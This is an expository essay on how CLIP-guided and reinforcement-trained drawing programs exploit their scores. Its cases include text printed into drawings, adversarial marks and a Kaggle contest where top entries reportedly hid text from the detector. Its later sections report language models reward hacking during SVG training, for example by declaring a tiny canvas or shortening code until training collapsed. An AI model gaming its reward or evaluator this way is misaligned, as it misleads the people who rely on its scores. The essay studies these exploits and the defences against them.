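A flamingo sketched with 4 strokes instead of 16 lost its eyes, feathers and feet but kept its pose, neck and legs. Vinker and colleagues write that a sketch limited to few strokes has to capture the essence of the object.

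Tests with people support this only for the larger budgets. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIPasso's sketches with drawings by people who had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each. Other people then labelled the sketches, choosing from 1,854 names. CLIPasso's most detailed sketches received much the same labels as human drawings of the same kinds of object, but its sparser sketches did not. The hurried human drawings were also more ambiguous than the slower ones, so a small budget makes a subject harder to recognize even when a person draws it. CLIPasso and people also seem to keep different things when they simplify.

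The strokes themselves may be part of the problem. *Conditional Human Sketch Synthesis with Explicit Abstraction Control* (2023) notes that CLIPasso's curves have a fixed number of control points, so a drawing with very few curves can't express its subject well. A curve with four control points can change its direction of bend at most twice, so it can't follow the whole outline of a flamingo, which a person can draw without lifting the pen.

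Starting positions also matter more when there are few strokes. In one example, Vinker and colleagues found that random starting positions led the program to put too many strokes on a person's hair and too few on the face. They instead start the strokes on the parts of the photograph that CLIP attends to most, run the program three times and keep the best result. CLIPDraw starts from random positions, so a poor drawing with 16 strokes may simply be due to where the strokes started.

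These sketches provide little evidence about exploits with text prompts, because the photograph already fixes where things should go. Writing FLAMINGO across the canvas would do little to match the bird's pose, but a program that has only the word "flamingo" to match lacks that check.

### Exact numbers, upper limits and costs

A budget of 50 shapes can be an exact count or an upper limit. CLIPasso keeps the width and opacity of its strokes constant, so every stroke stays visible even if the sketch needs only ten. CLIPDraw and the program by Tian and Ha can fade a shape until it disappears, so their budgets are upper limits. But neither method rewards removing a shape that has no effect on the score.

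Mathur and colleagues argue that surplus shapes cause clutter because, if ten shapes are enough to depict everything in the prompt, the score doesn't control the rest, which can remain as stray marks. This is true of marks that don't affect the CLIP score. But a visible mark will usually change the score at least slightly, so the search may instead use the surplus shapes for small gains in the score, including through exploits.

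Their remedy is to hide a random selection of shapes in every round. Hiding about 5 per cent usually gave cleaner sketches than hiding none, while hiding 10 per cent sometimes left a sketch incomplete. This should also weaken exploits that need many shapes to be visible at once. If the program hides each shape with a probability of 0.05, a 50-shape pattern is complete in only 8 per cent of rounds. The effect should be weaker on a word made of six strokes, which is complete in 74 per cent of rounds and may still be legible with a stroke missing.

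A program can also charge for each stroke, so that the search maximizes

score − c × number of strokes

where c is the cost of one stroke. A stroke then has to add more than c to the score to be worth keeping. At a cost of 0.001, the search would drop a hundred strokes that each add 0.0001. It would keep a six-stroke word that adds 0.03, because the word costs only 0.006. To remove the word, the cost would have to exceed 0.005 per stroke, and at that rate a drawing of 50 strokes would lose 0.25, more than most drawings could afford. A cost per stroke is therefore good at removing clutter and poor at removing efficient exploits.

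A penalty on the number of strokes suits evolution better than gradient descent, because the number changes in whole steps and so has no gradient. In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando and colleagues sometimes rewarded drawings for using fewer strokes, or for using more, but found that this was not critical.

Fernando and colleagues generally did not use a separate step to remove unnecessary marks. One reason may be that small drawings spread faster in their method because they take less time to score. The researchers considered this enough to shrink drawings where that was useful.

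However, speed only mildly favors small drawings. A large drawing that scores 0.001 more than a small one still wins when the two are compared, unless random distortions reverse the result. Speed matters most when two drawings score about the same, so it should help remove marks that add nothing to the score, but an exploit that clearly raises the score makes up for the extra time it takes.

### Do fewer strokes mean fewer exploits?

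Frans and colleagues argue that a search needs a restricted set of images to choose from, because simply maximizing a score leads to undesirable results. Using strokes is one restriction, and using only a few of them is a tighter one. In machine learning, a restriction that stops a search from fitting the quirks of its score is a regularizer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. With fewer strokes, a program can produce less fine detail.
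2. With less fine detail, it can make fewer pictures that score highly but mean nothing to people.
3. A high-scoring picture made of few strokes is therefore likely to have a recognizable form.

Limiting the number of strokes mostly limits detail too. Texture across a whole canvas takes many small marks, and 16 strokes can't supply them. But the limit doesn't control how thin the strokes are or how close together they are, so the program can still put fine detail in one corner. In collages, limiting the number of shapes doesn't limit detail, because a single photograph of a leaf already contains veins, shadows and a ragged edge.

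Allowing fewer strokes reduces detail and so leaves fewer misleading pictures, but it also leaves fewer recognizable ones. It helps only if it rules out a larger share of the misleading pictures than of the recognizable ones. Suppose a million recognizable pictures and a million misleading ones score highly with 256 strokes. If 16 strokes leave 10,000 recognizable pictures and 1,000 misleading ones, ten in eleven of the remaining high-scoring pictures are recognizable. If 16 strokes instead leave 1,000 recognizable pictures and 10,000 misleading ones, only one in eleven is recognizable.

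Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the exploit. A pattern of faint dots across the canvas takes many marks, while a crude tower takes only a few lines, so a small budget should rule out the dots before the tower. Other exploits also need only a few marks. In Fernando and colleagues' evolved apple, two purple marks affected the score without depicting anything obviously connected with an apple.

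Simple shapes can also mislead image classifiers, and Williams and Li needed only faint circles and triangles to do it. White's tick was made with a few strokes of ink, yet one classifier scored it higher than any real tick photograph he compared it with. Neither experiment used CLIP, so neither shows how often a search for a high CLIP score would find such shapes.

The argument also requires a high score, which a low limit on strokes or shapes may prevent. It doesn't cover a four-stroke drawing with a low score, which is the result of a failed search.

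CLIPDraw's drawings made without random distortions show that limiting a drawing to 256 strokes is not enough to prevent exploits. Frans and colleagues don't report the same test with 16 strokes. Vinker and colleagues use CLIPDraw's distortions to prevent what they call adversarial sketches, so they evidently did not want to rely on a small number of strokes alone. Their published sketches don't show whether four strokes would have been safe without the distortions.

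### Sixteen strokes are enough to write

The word CAT takes about six strokes: one curve for the C, three lines for the A and two for the T. A program limited to 16 strokes can write the word and still have about ten left to draw the animal.

Longer words are harder to fit. EIFFEL takes 17 strokes if every straight line counts as one, which is just over the limit. The program could still write part of the word, or join two lines into one bent stroke. Flat triangles have capped opacity, so a dark bar takes about seven of them. The eight bars of CAT would therefore take about 56 triangles, more than a limit of 50, though a fainter version of the word would fit.

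Even when a drawing has enough strokes to write a word, the word may not be the best use of them. A drawing with 256 strokes can use six for a word and lose almost nothing, because its last six strokes add very little. If it has only 16 strokes, those six might be more useful as ears and whiskers.

A rough calculation shows how the best choice could change. Suppose a blank canvas scores 0.20 for "cat", a perfect drawing scores 0.38, and every eight strokes close half of the remaining gap. A drawing with k strokes then scores

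0.38 − 0.18 × 0.5^(k/8)

Suppose also that adding the word to a drawing raises its CLIP score by 0.03, the average Lin and colleagues measured for text in web images, and that the word by itself scores 0.317, their average for printed words on plain backgrounds.

| Stroke budget | All strokes on the cat | Six on the word, the rest on the cat | Only the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.290 | 0.259 | 0.317 |
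| 16 | 0.335 | 0.334 | 0.317 |
| 32 | 0.369 | 0.391 | 0.317 |
| 256 | 0.380 | 0.410 | 0.317 |

In this example, with 32 strokes or more, the highest-scoring drawing includes both the cat and the word. With 16, the cat alone scores very slightly higher than the two together. With 8, the word alone scores highest, because there are too few strokes to draw a good cat.

The numbers are invented apart from the two averages. A word made of six uneven curves would probably score lower than a printed one. The number of strokes at which writing the word scores higher than drawing the subject also depends on the subject. A crescent moon takes one or two strokes while MOON takes at least six, so a low stroke limit favours drawing it. A bicycle is harder to draw than a cat, so the word might score higher than the drawing at a larger stroke limit.

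### Measuring exploits at different budgets

Frans and colleagues, Tian and Ha, Mirowski and colleagues, and Mathur and colleagues show pictures made with different budgets, but none reports how often exploits appear at each budget. Their examples support the claim that the budget controls the level of detail. The claim that small budgets reduce exploits rests mainly on the argument that a small budget acts as a regularizer.

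One could test the effect of stroke count directly by running CLIPDraw on the same prompts with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 strokes, then asking people who don't know the prompts to name each subject and point out any lettering. If lettering appeared in 30 per cent of drawings at one stroke count and 15 per cent at another, about 120 drawings at each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Testing all six counts would take 720 drawings, or 12 to 24 hours at CLIPDraw's usual speed of one or two minutes per drawing.

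The share of drawings that people can name matters as much as a fall in lettering when deciding whether to recommend a small budget, because a blank canvas has no lettering. Running the test with and without random distortions would show whether a small budget adds any protection when distortions are already in use.

### Designs that have to carry weight

A drawing can also be restricted in ways other than limiting the number of shapes. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (Barber, Henry and Haile, 2026) uses CLIP to design towers, bridges and beams that must also carry a load. The program works on a grid in which each cell can be solid, empty or in between. A steep function pushes the cells towards solid or empty, so the program can make little use of grey shading.

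The search minimizes

L = c + β₁m − β₂v

where c measures how much the structure gives way under the load, m is the difference between the amount of material and a target amount, and v is the CLIP score. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much material and appearance count. In the tower designs they are 50 and 100, and the target is to fill 30 per cent of the space. If v is the plain cosine, filling one percentage point too much costs 0.5, which a rise of 0.005 in the CLIP score would offset. The material term thus acts like a cost per stroke, except that it charges for area and also penalizes using too little.

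When Barber and colleagues used only the CLIP score, the designs showed the features in the prompt but contained floating pieces, such as clouds around a tower. Clouds are fine in a picture of a tower but useless in a plan for building one, so here they count as exploits.

The program removes these floating pieces with a mask. A physics simulator calculates how much each cell contributes to carrying the load, and the program blanks out cells that contribute almost nothing before CLIP scores the design. The mask is stricter than a penalty on material. With a penalty, a floating cloud would still be worth adding if it raised the CLIP score by more than the penalty for its material, but a cloud that has been blanked out can't raise the score. When the mask was switched off, the floating material returned.

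The mask left some disconnected fragments in the tower designs, which Barber and colleagues removed by hand. They also kept CLIPDraw's random crops and perspective warps, so their results don't show what the physical constraints would achieve without these augmentations.

According to Barber and colleagues, an earlier method by Shengze Zhong and colleagues let the program choose colours as well as the structure, and the program raised the visual score by painting off-white windows onto solid walls, without changing the building. Barber and colleagues' designs are black and white, so a window can appear in the image CLIP scores only if there is a hole in the wall.

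Barber and colleagues confirmed in laboratory tests that the designs could carry a load. They printed three copies of each of three beams and tested them in bending. The beam designed without CLIP bent least. Under the same force, one with a honeycomb pattern bent 13 per cent more, and one with a large arch 19 per cent more. These tests measured only strength and stiffness. The paper relies on the CLIP score and the reader's own judgement to assess appearance.

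Carrying weight is also a different requirement from looking like the subject. For the prompt "A stack of letters", the finished tower's supports resembled letters. This isn't an exploit, since the prompt asked for letters, but it shows that lettering can remain despite the mask if it holds something up. In another test, the program adapted a picture of a robot to carry a load from above. It removed the arms, because they supported almost nothing, and used the material to thicken the head and body.

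## Scores that combine several judges

In the tower designs by Barber and colleagues, a physics simulator blocked some exploits because it measured something that CLIP doesn't. Drawing programs can also combine different judges, meaning any models or rules whose output counts towards the score. If a search can get a high score from an image-text model by writing the prompt's words in the picture, designers can add a text detector, a model that answers questions about the picture, or a model that rates its appearance. Judges that test different things should share fewer weaknesses than several versions of CLIP do.

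### The "Drawing with LLMs" contest

In 2025, entrants in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, competed hard to maximise a combined score. The contest, "Drawing with LLMs" (large language models), asked for programs that turned a short description into an SVG (scalable vector graphics) file, which stores a drawing as code, such as a list of circles and paths with their coordinates and colours.

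Ansah, one of the entrants, lists the rules in *Natural Language to SVG Generation by Enforcing Constraints through Reinforcement Learning*. A file could be no longer than 10,000 bytes, could use only approved elements and attributes, and could not contain pixel images or data from outside sources. The program had to return each drawing within five minutes and the whole set within nine hours.

The size limit effectively limits how many shapes a drawing can use. A plain coloured triangle takes about 46 bytes in compact SVG code, so a file has room for roughly 200 triangles, which is plenty for a picture and a word.

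Kaggle's metric turned each file into an image of 384 by 384 pixels and computed three scores:

- Q, the question score. PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images, received multiple-choice questions about the description. Q is the average probability it gave to the right answers.
- A, the aesthetic score. A small network took the picture's CLIP vector and predicted how highly people would rate the picture out of ten. The metric divided this by ten.
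- T, the text score. PaliGemma 2 transcribed any text in the picture. The first four characters were free, and each further one multiplied T by 1/e, or about 0.37.

The final score was

score = T / (0.8/Q + 0.2/A)

Without T, this is a weighted harmonic mean with 80 per cent of the weight on Q.

The metric also distorted the pictures. For Q and A it cropped up to 3 per cent from each side, smoothed the picture with several filters and applied JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail. For T it cropped up to 5 per cent from each side of the original picture and compressed the result, without smoothing.

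Suppose a drawing should show a red circle, and PaliGemma is asked whether there is a red circle and which of four shapes is present. If it gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, Q is 0.8. With an aesthetic score of 0.5 and no text, the drawing scores 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.714. The table shows how some changes would affect the score.

| Drawing | Q | A | Characters detected | Final score |
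|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.714 |
| More attractive | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.778 |
| Clearer circle | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.805 |
| Word CIRCLE added, detected | 0.95 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.109 |
| Word CIRCLE added, not detected | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.805 |

On paint.wtf, a high enough match with the prompt could outweigh the points subtracted for writing, but here no drawing can make up for losing 86 per cent of its score. In this example, adding the word lowers the average score if the detector reads it in more than about 13 per cent of random crops. If the detector never reads it, adding the word raises the score exactly as much as drawing a clearer circle does.

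### How the leading entries scored

clarkkev, in *SVG Diffusion*, describes the program that finished fourth and says it was the only one in the top five that did not "attack" the metric. By this account, the entries in first and second place hid text in their drawings, while those in third and fifth place found ways to optimize the aesthetic score directly.

This is one competitor's account of rivals' methods, and it favors the fourth-place entry. Hidden text is a clearer case of an exploit, but the word "attack" suggests a sharper line around the aesthetic score than there is, because clarkkev's fourth-place program also came from optimizing a score. clarkkev first trained a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 with DRaFT, a method that uses gradients to raise a reward, apparently to produce good pictures in a vector style. clarkkev then used the generator to make a picture,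 converted the picture to rough shapes and refined them with a differentiable renderer.

The result is weak evidence of how many entrants looked for loopholes. If four entrants out of a hundred find an exploit worth more than the difference between a good drawing and an average one, those four will take the top places. The fourth-place finish also shows that an entry could rank near the top without such exploits.

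### Which assumption failed

Hidden text can improve the score only if it raises Q or A while the detector reports few or no characters beyond the four allowed without penalty. The metric depended on the detector being able to transcribe any writing clear enough to influence the answers.

Answering a question and transcribing text are different tasks, so a mark can affect PaliGemma's answer without appearing in its transcription. The assumption may have seemed safe because PaliGemma did both, but the model received differently processed copies of the picture for the two tasks. Finding no text in one copy therefore did not guarantee that the other had no legible writing.

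The aesthetic score came from a network trained on people's ratings of existing pictures, not of pictures adjusted to score well. The score also doesn't depend on the prompt, so a change that raises it for one drawing may also raise it for many others.

The harmonic mean gave entrants a reason to work on A despite its 20 per cent weight. Whenever Q is more than twice A, a small gain in A raises the final score more than an equal gain in Q. For an entry with a Q of 0.95, this holds when A is below 0.475.

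Entrants could also download the models behind all three scores and test drawings on their own computers. Suppose a misleading drawing has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three judges, independently of the others. Only one such drawing in 1,000 would get past all three, but a search through 100,000 of them would still find about 100.

### Language models that learn from image scores

A language model can write SVG code directly. Reinforcement learning can then improve the model by rendering its drawings, scoring them and making the code of the better ones more likely. Exploits matter more here than in a search for a single picture, because training changes the model itself. An exploit it learns on a few prompts can appear in its drawings for many others.

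In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several drawings for each prompt, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each drawing's reward. Suppose four drawings of a cat receive 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.69, and only the last contains the word "cat". The average is 0.63, so training makes only the drawing with the word more likely.

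Chen and colleagues also divide each difference by the group's standard deviation, so the drawing with the word would get the same boost if all the differences in the example were ten times smaller. An exploit that adds very little to the reward can therefore have a large effect when the drawings are otherwise about equally good.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on 95,026 examples. Half were captions of photographs and half were descriptions of vector illustrations. Their main reward was

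reward = F × (cosine + 1)/2

The cosine came from the image-text scorer SigLIP. F was 1 if the answer had the required format and its code produced an image, and 0 otherwise.

SVG has elements that display typed text, so a language model can print a whole caption without drawing the letters. Chen and colleagues note that this can game CLIP rewards, and they set F to 0 for any drawing that used those elements. They also removed illustrations centred on text from the training data.

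The ban applies to the code, so the model can still build letters out of lines and curves. That is much harder for a language model than typing a caption, so the ban may be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues don't report how often captions appeared before the ban or how often drawn letters appeared after it.

Judges not used in training also gave the drawings higher scores. The table compares the model, before and after training, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, a leading commercial model at the time.

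| Judge | Before | After | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.184 | 0.272 | 0.284 |
| Questions about the picture | 0.325 | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Predicted human preference | 0.125 | 0.164 | 0.181 |
| Attributes, positions and counts, out of 100 | 8.8 | 60.8 | 84.8 |

These gains are good evidence that the drawings improved in ways other than scoring higher on SigLIP. But the ranking depends on the judge. The trained model scores slightly higher than Claude on questions about the picture and far lower on attributes, positions and counts.

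The score for drawing the requested number of each object also fell during training, from a peak of 64.2 at step 360 to 52.4 at step 780, while the score for giving objects the right colours rose from 81.0 to 84.7. The SigLIP scores of the model's best drawings were still improving in later training. One likely explanation is that SigLIP, like CLIP, is weak at counting, so drawing the right number of objects did little to raise the SigLIP score. These scores come from a single training run, and some vary a lot between checkpoints, but the fall in counting was fairly steady.

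Chen and colleagues also tested a second judge by adding a reward for similarity to a reference picture, measured by DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. They tried four sizes of DINOv2. The score on questions about the picture was 0.596 without DINOv2 and between 0.594 and 0.597 with it. Predicted human preference rose from 0.175 to at most 0.178. The diversity score of the drawings fell with all four sizes, from 0.189 to between 0.152 and 0.187. Chen and colleagues left DINOv2 out of the final reward.

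Changing the main judge had a more visible effect. A small bias in a scorer can shape the style of every drawing the model makes. A model rewarded by CLIP tended to use pure colours such as red and blue, while one rewarded by SigLIP tended to use greyish ones.

### Three exploits in one training project

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to copy images as SVG code and to draw from text. They describe three cases in which a model exploited its reward.

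When asked to draw from text, the model often printed the exact prompt on the canvas, which raised its CLIP reward. Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements before rendering and adding a vision-language model as a judge. The judge was given the drawing and the description and answered yes or no to whether they matched. They present the two remedies together, so their report doesn't show how much the new judge contributed.

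Deleting the text is milder than Chen and colleagues' ban. A drawing with a printed caption still gets the reward for the rest of the picture, so training removes the caption's benefit without penalizing it.

A model trained to copy images as SVG files learned to exploit the size of the canvas. An SVG file can declare its own coordinate area, and the training program used this area to set the size of the rendered image. The model declared an area of one unit by one unit, so the program rendered a tiny image and shrank the original to match, which removed nearly all the detail in which the two could differ. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the original's size.

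The third case came from a reward for short code. If L is the length of the model's code and L₀ the length of the reference code, the reward was

R = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

Code the same length as the reference earns a length reward of 0.75, and code half that length or shorter earns 1, so this reward never discourages the model from cutting too much. In some runs the code kept getting shorter until training broke down. By Rodriguez and colleagues' formula, the reward is flat below half length, although they say it keeps rising. They made training more stable by giving the length reward a weight of 0.1 at first and increasing it gradually.

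The three cases show that these exploits occur, and that a reward for something as harmless as short code can cause one, but none includes a count of how often they happen.

Ansah's contest entry also used reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for the format of the answer, the file size, the start and end of the code, and the match between picture and text. If the rewards simply add up, an empty drawing in the correct format earns 3 of the 4 available points. But GRPO compares drawings within a group, so once every answer has the right format, those 3 points cancel out and only the match with the text makes a difference. Ansah mentions occasional reward hacking early in training but gives no examples or numbers.

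### When the same kind of model trains and tests

Rodriguez and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-VL vision-language model to reward drawings and a larger model from the same family to evaluate the results. On photo captions, the larger model's average accuracy rating rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, while the CLIP score rose from 22.5 to 24.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. For a model trained on icon descriptions, the accuracy rating on icons rose from 3.77 to 4.13, while the CLIP score rose only from 30.09 to 30.28.

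The drawings may have improved in ways that CLIP scores don't capture. Rodriguez and colleagues favour this explanation, because CLIP was trained mainly on natural images and SVG drawings look very different. They also adjusted the instructions for the larger model to bring its ratings closer to people's preferences. Another possibility is that the drawings came to match what one model family rates highly. Ratings from people who did not know which drawings came from the trained model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

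Rodriguez and colleagues also found CLIP rewards ineffective for this task, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest this doesn't hold in general. With CLIP as the only image-text reward, Chen's model scored 0.545 or 0.571 on questions about the picture, depending on the CLIP version, up from 0.325 before training. The two teams used different language models and training data, which could explain the disagreement.

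### Single scores and comparisons in pairs

A vision-language model can also compare two drawings instead of scoring them separately. Krol and McCormack tested this in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity. Their drawing program imitates a harmonograph, a nineteenth-century device that draws looping patterns with swinging pendulums. The program has 17 adjustable parameters and produces abstract line drawings that usually have no recognizable subject.

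They compared two ways of ranking the drawings. CLIP-IQA scores a picture against two opposite prompts, here "good design" and "bad design". If the picture's cosines with the two prompts are s₁ and s₂, the score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s₁ − s₂)))

Krol and McCormack print the formula without the factor k, but their scores, such as 0.86, are too high for ordinary CLIP cosines unless k is large. At k = 100, a cosine lead of 0.018 for "good design" gives a score of 0.86.

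The other method gives two drawings and written instructions to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The model describes each drawing, gives a reason and then picks a winner or declares a draw. The Glicko rating system, developed for competitive games such as chess, turns the results into a ranking.

For the benchmark, the artist who made the drawing program ranked 100 designs by comparing 1,500 pairs. The table shows how closely each method agreed with that ranking.

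| Method | Rank correlation with the artist | Shared designs in the top 20 | Time for 100 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 9 | Under 1 second |
| All 4,950 pairs | 0.80 | 9 | About 16 minutes |
| A tenth of the pairs | 0.75 | about 8 | About 1.6 minutes |

The overlaps come from the published similarity scores, and the last time figure assumes that each comparison takes equally long. Asking for a decision without descriptions or reasons lowered the correlation for the full set of pairs to 0.64. Older measures based on a drawing's visual complexity had correlations between 0.06 and 0.43.

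The high correlations are probably due largely to the mix of designs, which included random drawings, many of them poor, and ones chosen for their quality. A method can get most of the ranking right just by separating messy tangles from clear patterns. On average, each method's top ten included only one of the artist's ten favourites, the same as random choice would achieve. This is a serious weakness in a search, because evolution builds on the top-ranked designs.

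The benchmark gives little reason to use comparisons, but the artist preferred them. With CLIP-IQA, changing the prompts to "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" made little visible difference and produced nothing like an insect. The artist felt that instructions had more influence with the vision-language model, and one run produced shapes resembling butterflies. General instructions to judge as an art critic still worked better than requests for particular forms. The finding comes from one artist who knew which method was running, so it describes the experience of control and not a measured improvement in the drawings.

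Comparing every pair of drawings is manageable for small populations. The default population of 26 has 325 pairs, which would take about a minute per generation at the benchmark's speed. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the population, so doubling the population would roughly quadruple the time.

The comparisons also had a recurring bias that often made the drawings too dark and dense after several generations, and instructions to avoid this did not fully solve the problem. Comparing each drawing with many others averages out occasional mistakes, but it doesn't remove a preference that affects most comparisons. A ranking also has no fixed standard, so one drawing still comes first even if every drawing in the generation is too dark.

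### Is each new judge a new target?

One objection to combining judges is that each one gives the search something else to exploit. The contest and the SVG experiments partly support this. Contest entrants could gain by optimizing the aesthetic score, and Rodriguez and colleagues' model kept shortening its drawings partly because short code was rewarded.

Those two judges both gave higher scores for more of something. A text detector that can only subtract points acts as a veto instead. It adds no new goal for the search, because a drawing without text can't gain points by changing further to satisfy it. The search can still find exploits that the detector misses, but a veto is safer than a bonus for preventing a known exploit.

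A veto can also reject fair depictions. Kaggle's four free characters are enough for the word on a stop sign but not for the name of a shop. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their test sets by leaving out prompts that contained words such as "sign", "logo" and "label". That makes the test of drawing ability cleaner, but it doesn't measure how the method handles subjects that need lettering.

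The rule for combining judges' scores also affects which exploits the search keeps. Suppose a drawing scores 0.6 with each of two judges, and an exploit raises one score to 0.9 while lowering the other to 0.4. The ordinary average rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so the search keeps the exploit, whereas the harmonic mean falls to 0.55, so a search using that would reject it. The harmonic mean helps only when the exploit lowers another judge's score. If the second score stays at 0.6, both averages rise and the search keeps the exploit either way.

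Even an imperfect veto can remove the easiest exploits. Writing the prompt plainly in the drawing ranked high on paint.wtf, but it would have lost nearly all its points in the Kaggle contest, so entrants there had to find writing that the detector missed. That extra difficulty may be enough protection for an artist who generates a few dozen drawings. A contest tests the veto much more harshly, because many people search for the same weakness and the ranking puts those who find it at the top.

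Designers can also keep one judge out of the search and use it only to check the results, as Chen and colleagues did with several of their judges. This works best if they use it rarely, because repeatedly choosing the version it scores highest makes it another target of the search. In the contest, entrants could optimize the same metric that decided the ranking. A human inspection of the top drawings before the ranking was final would have added an independent check where exploits were most likely.
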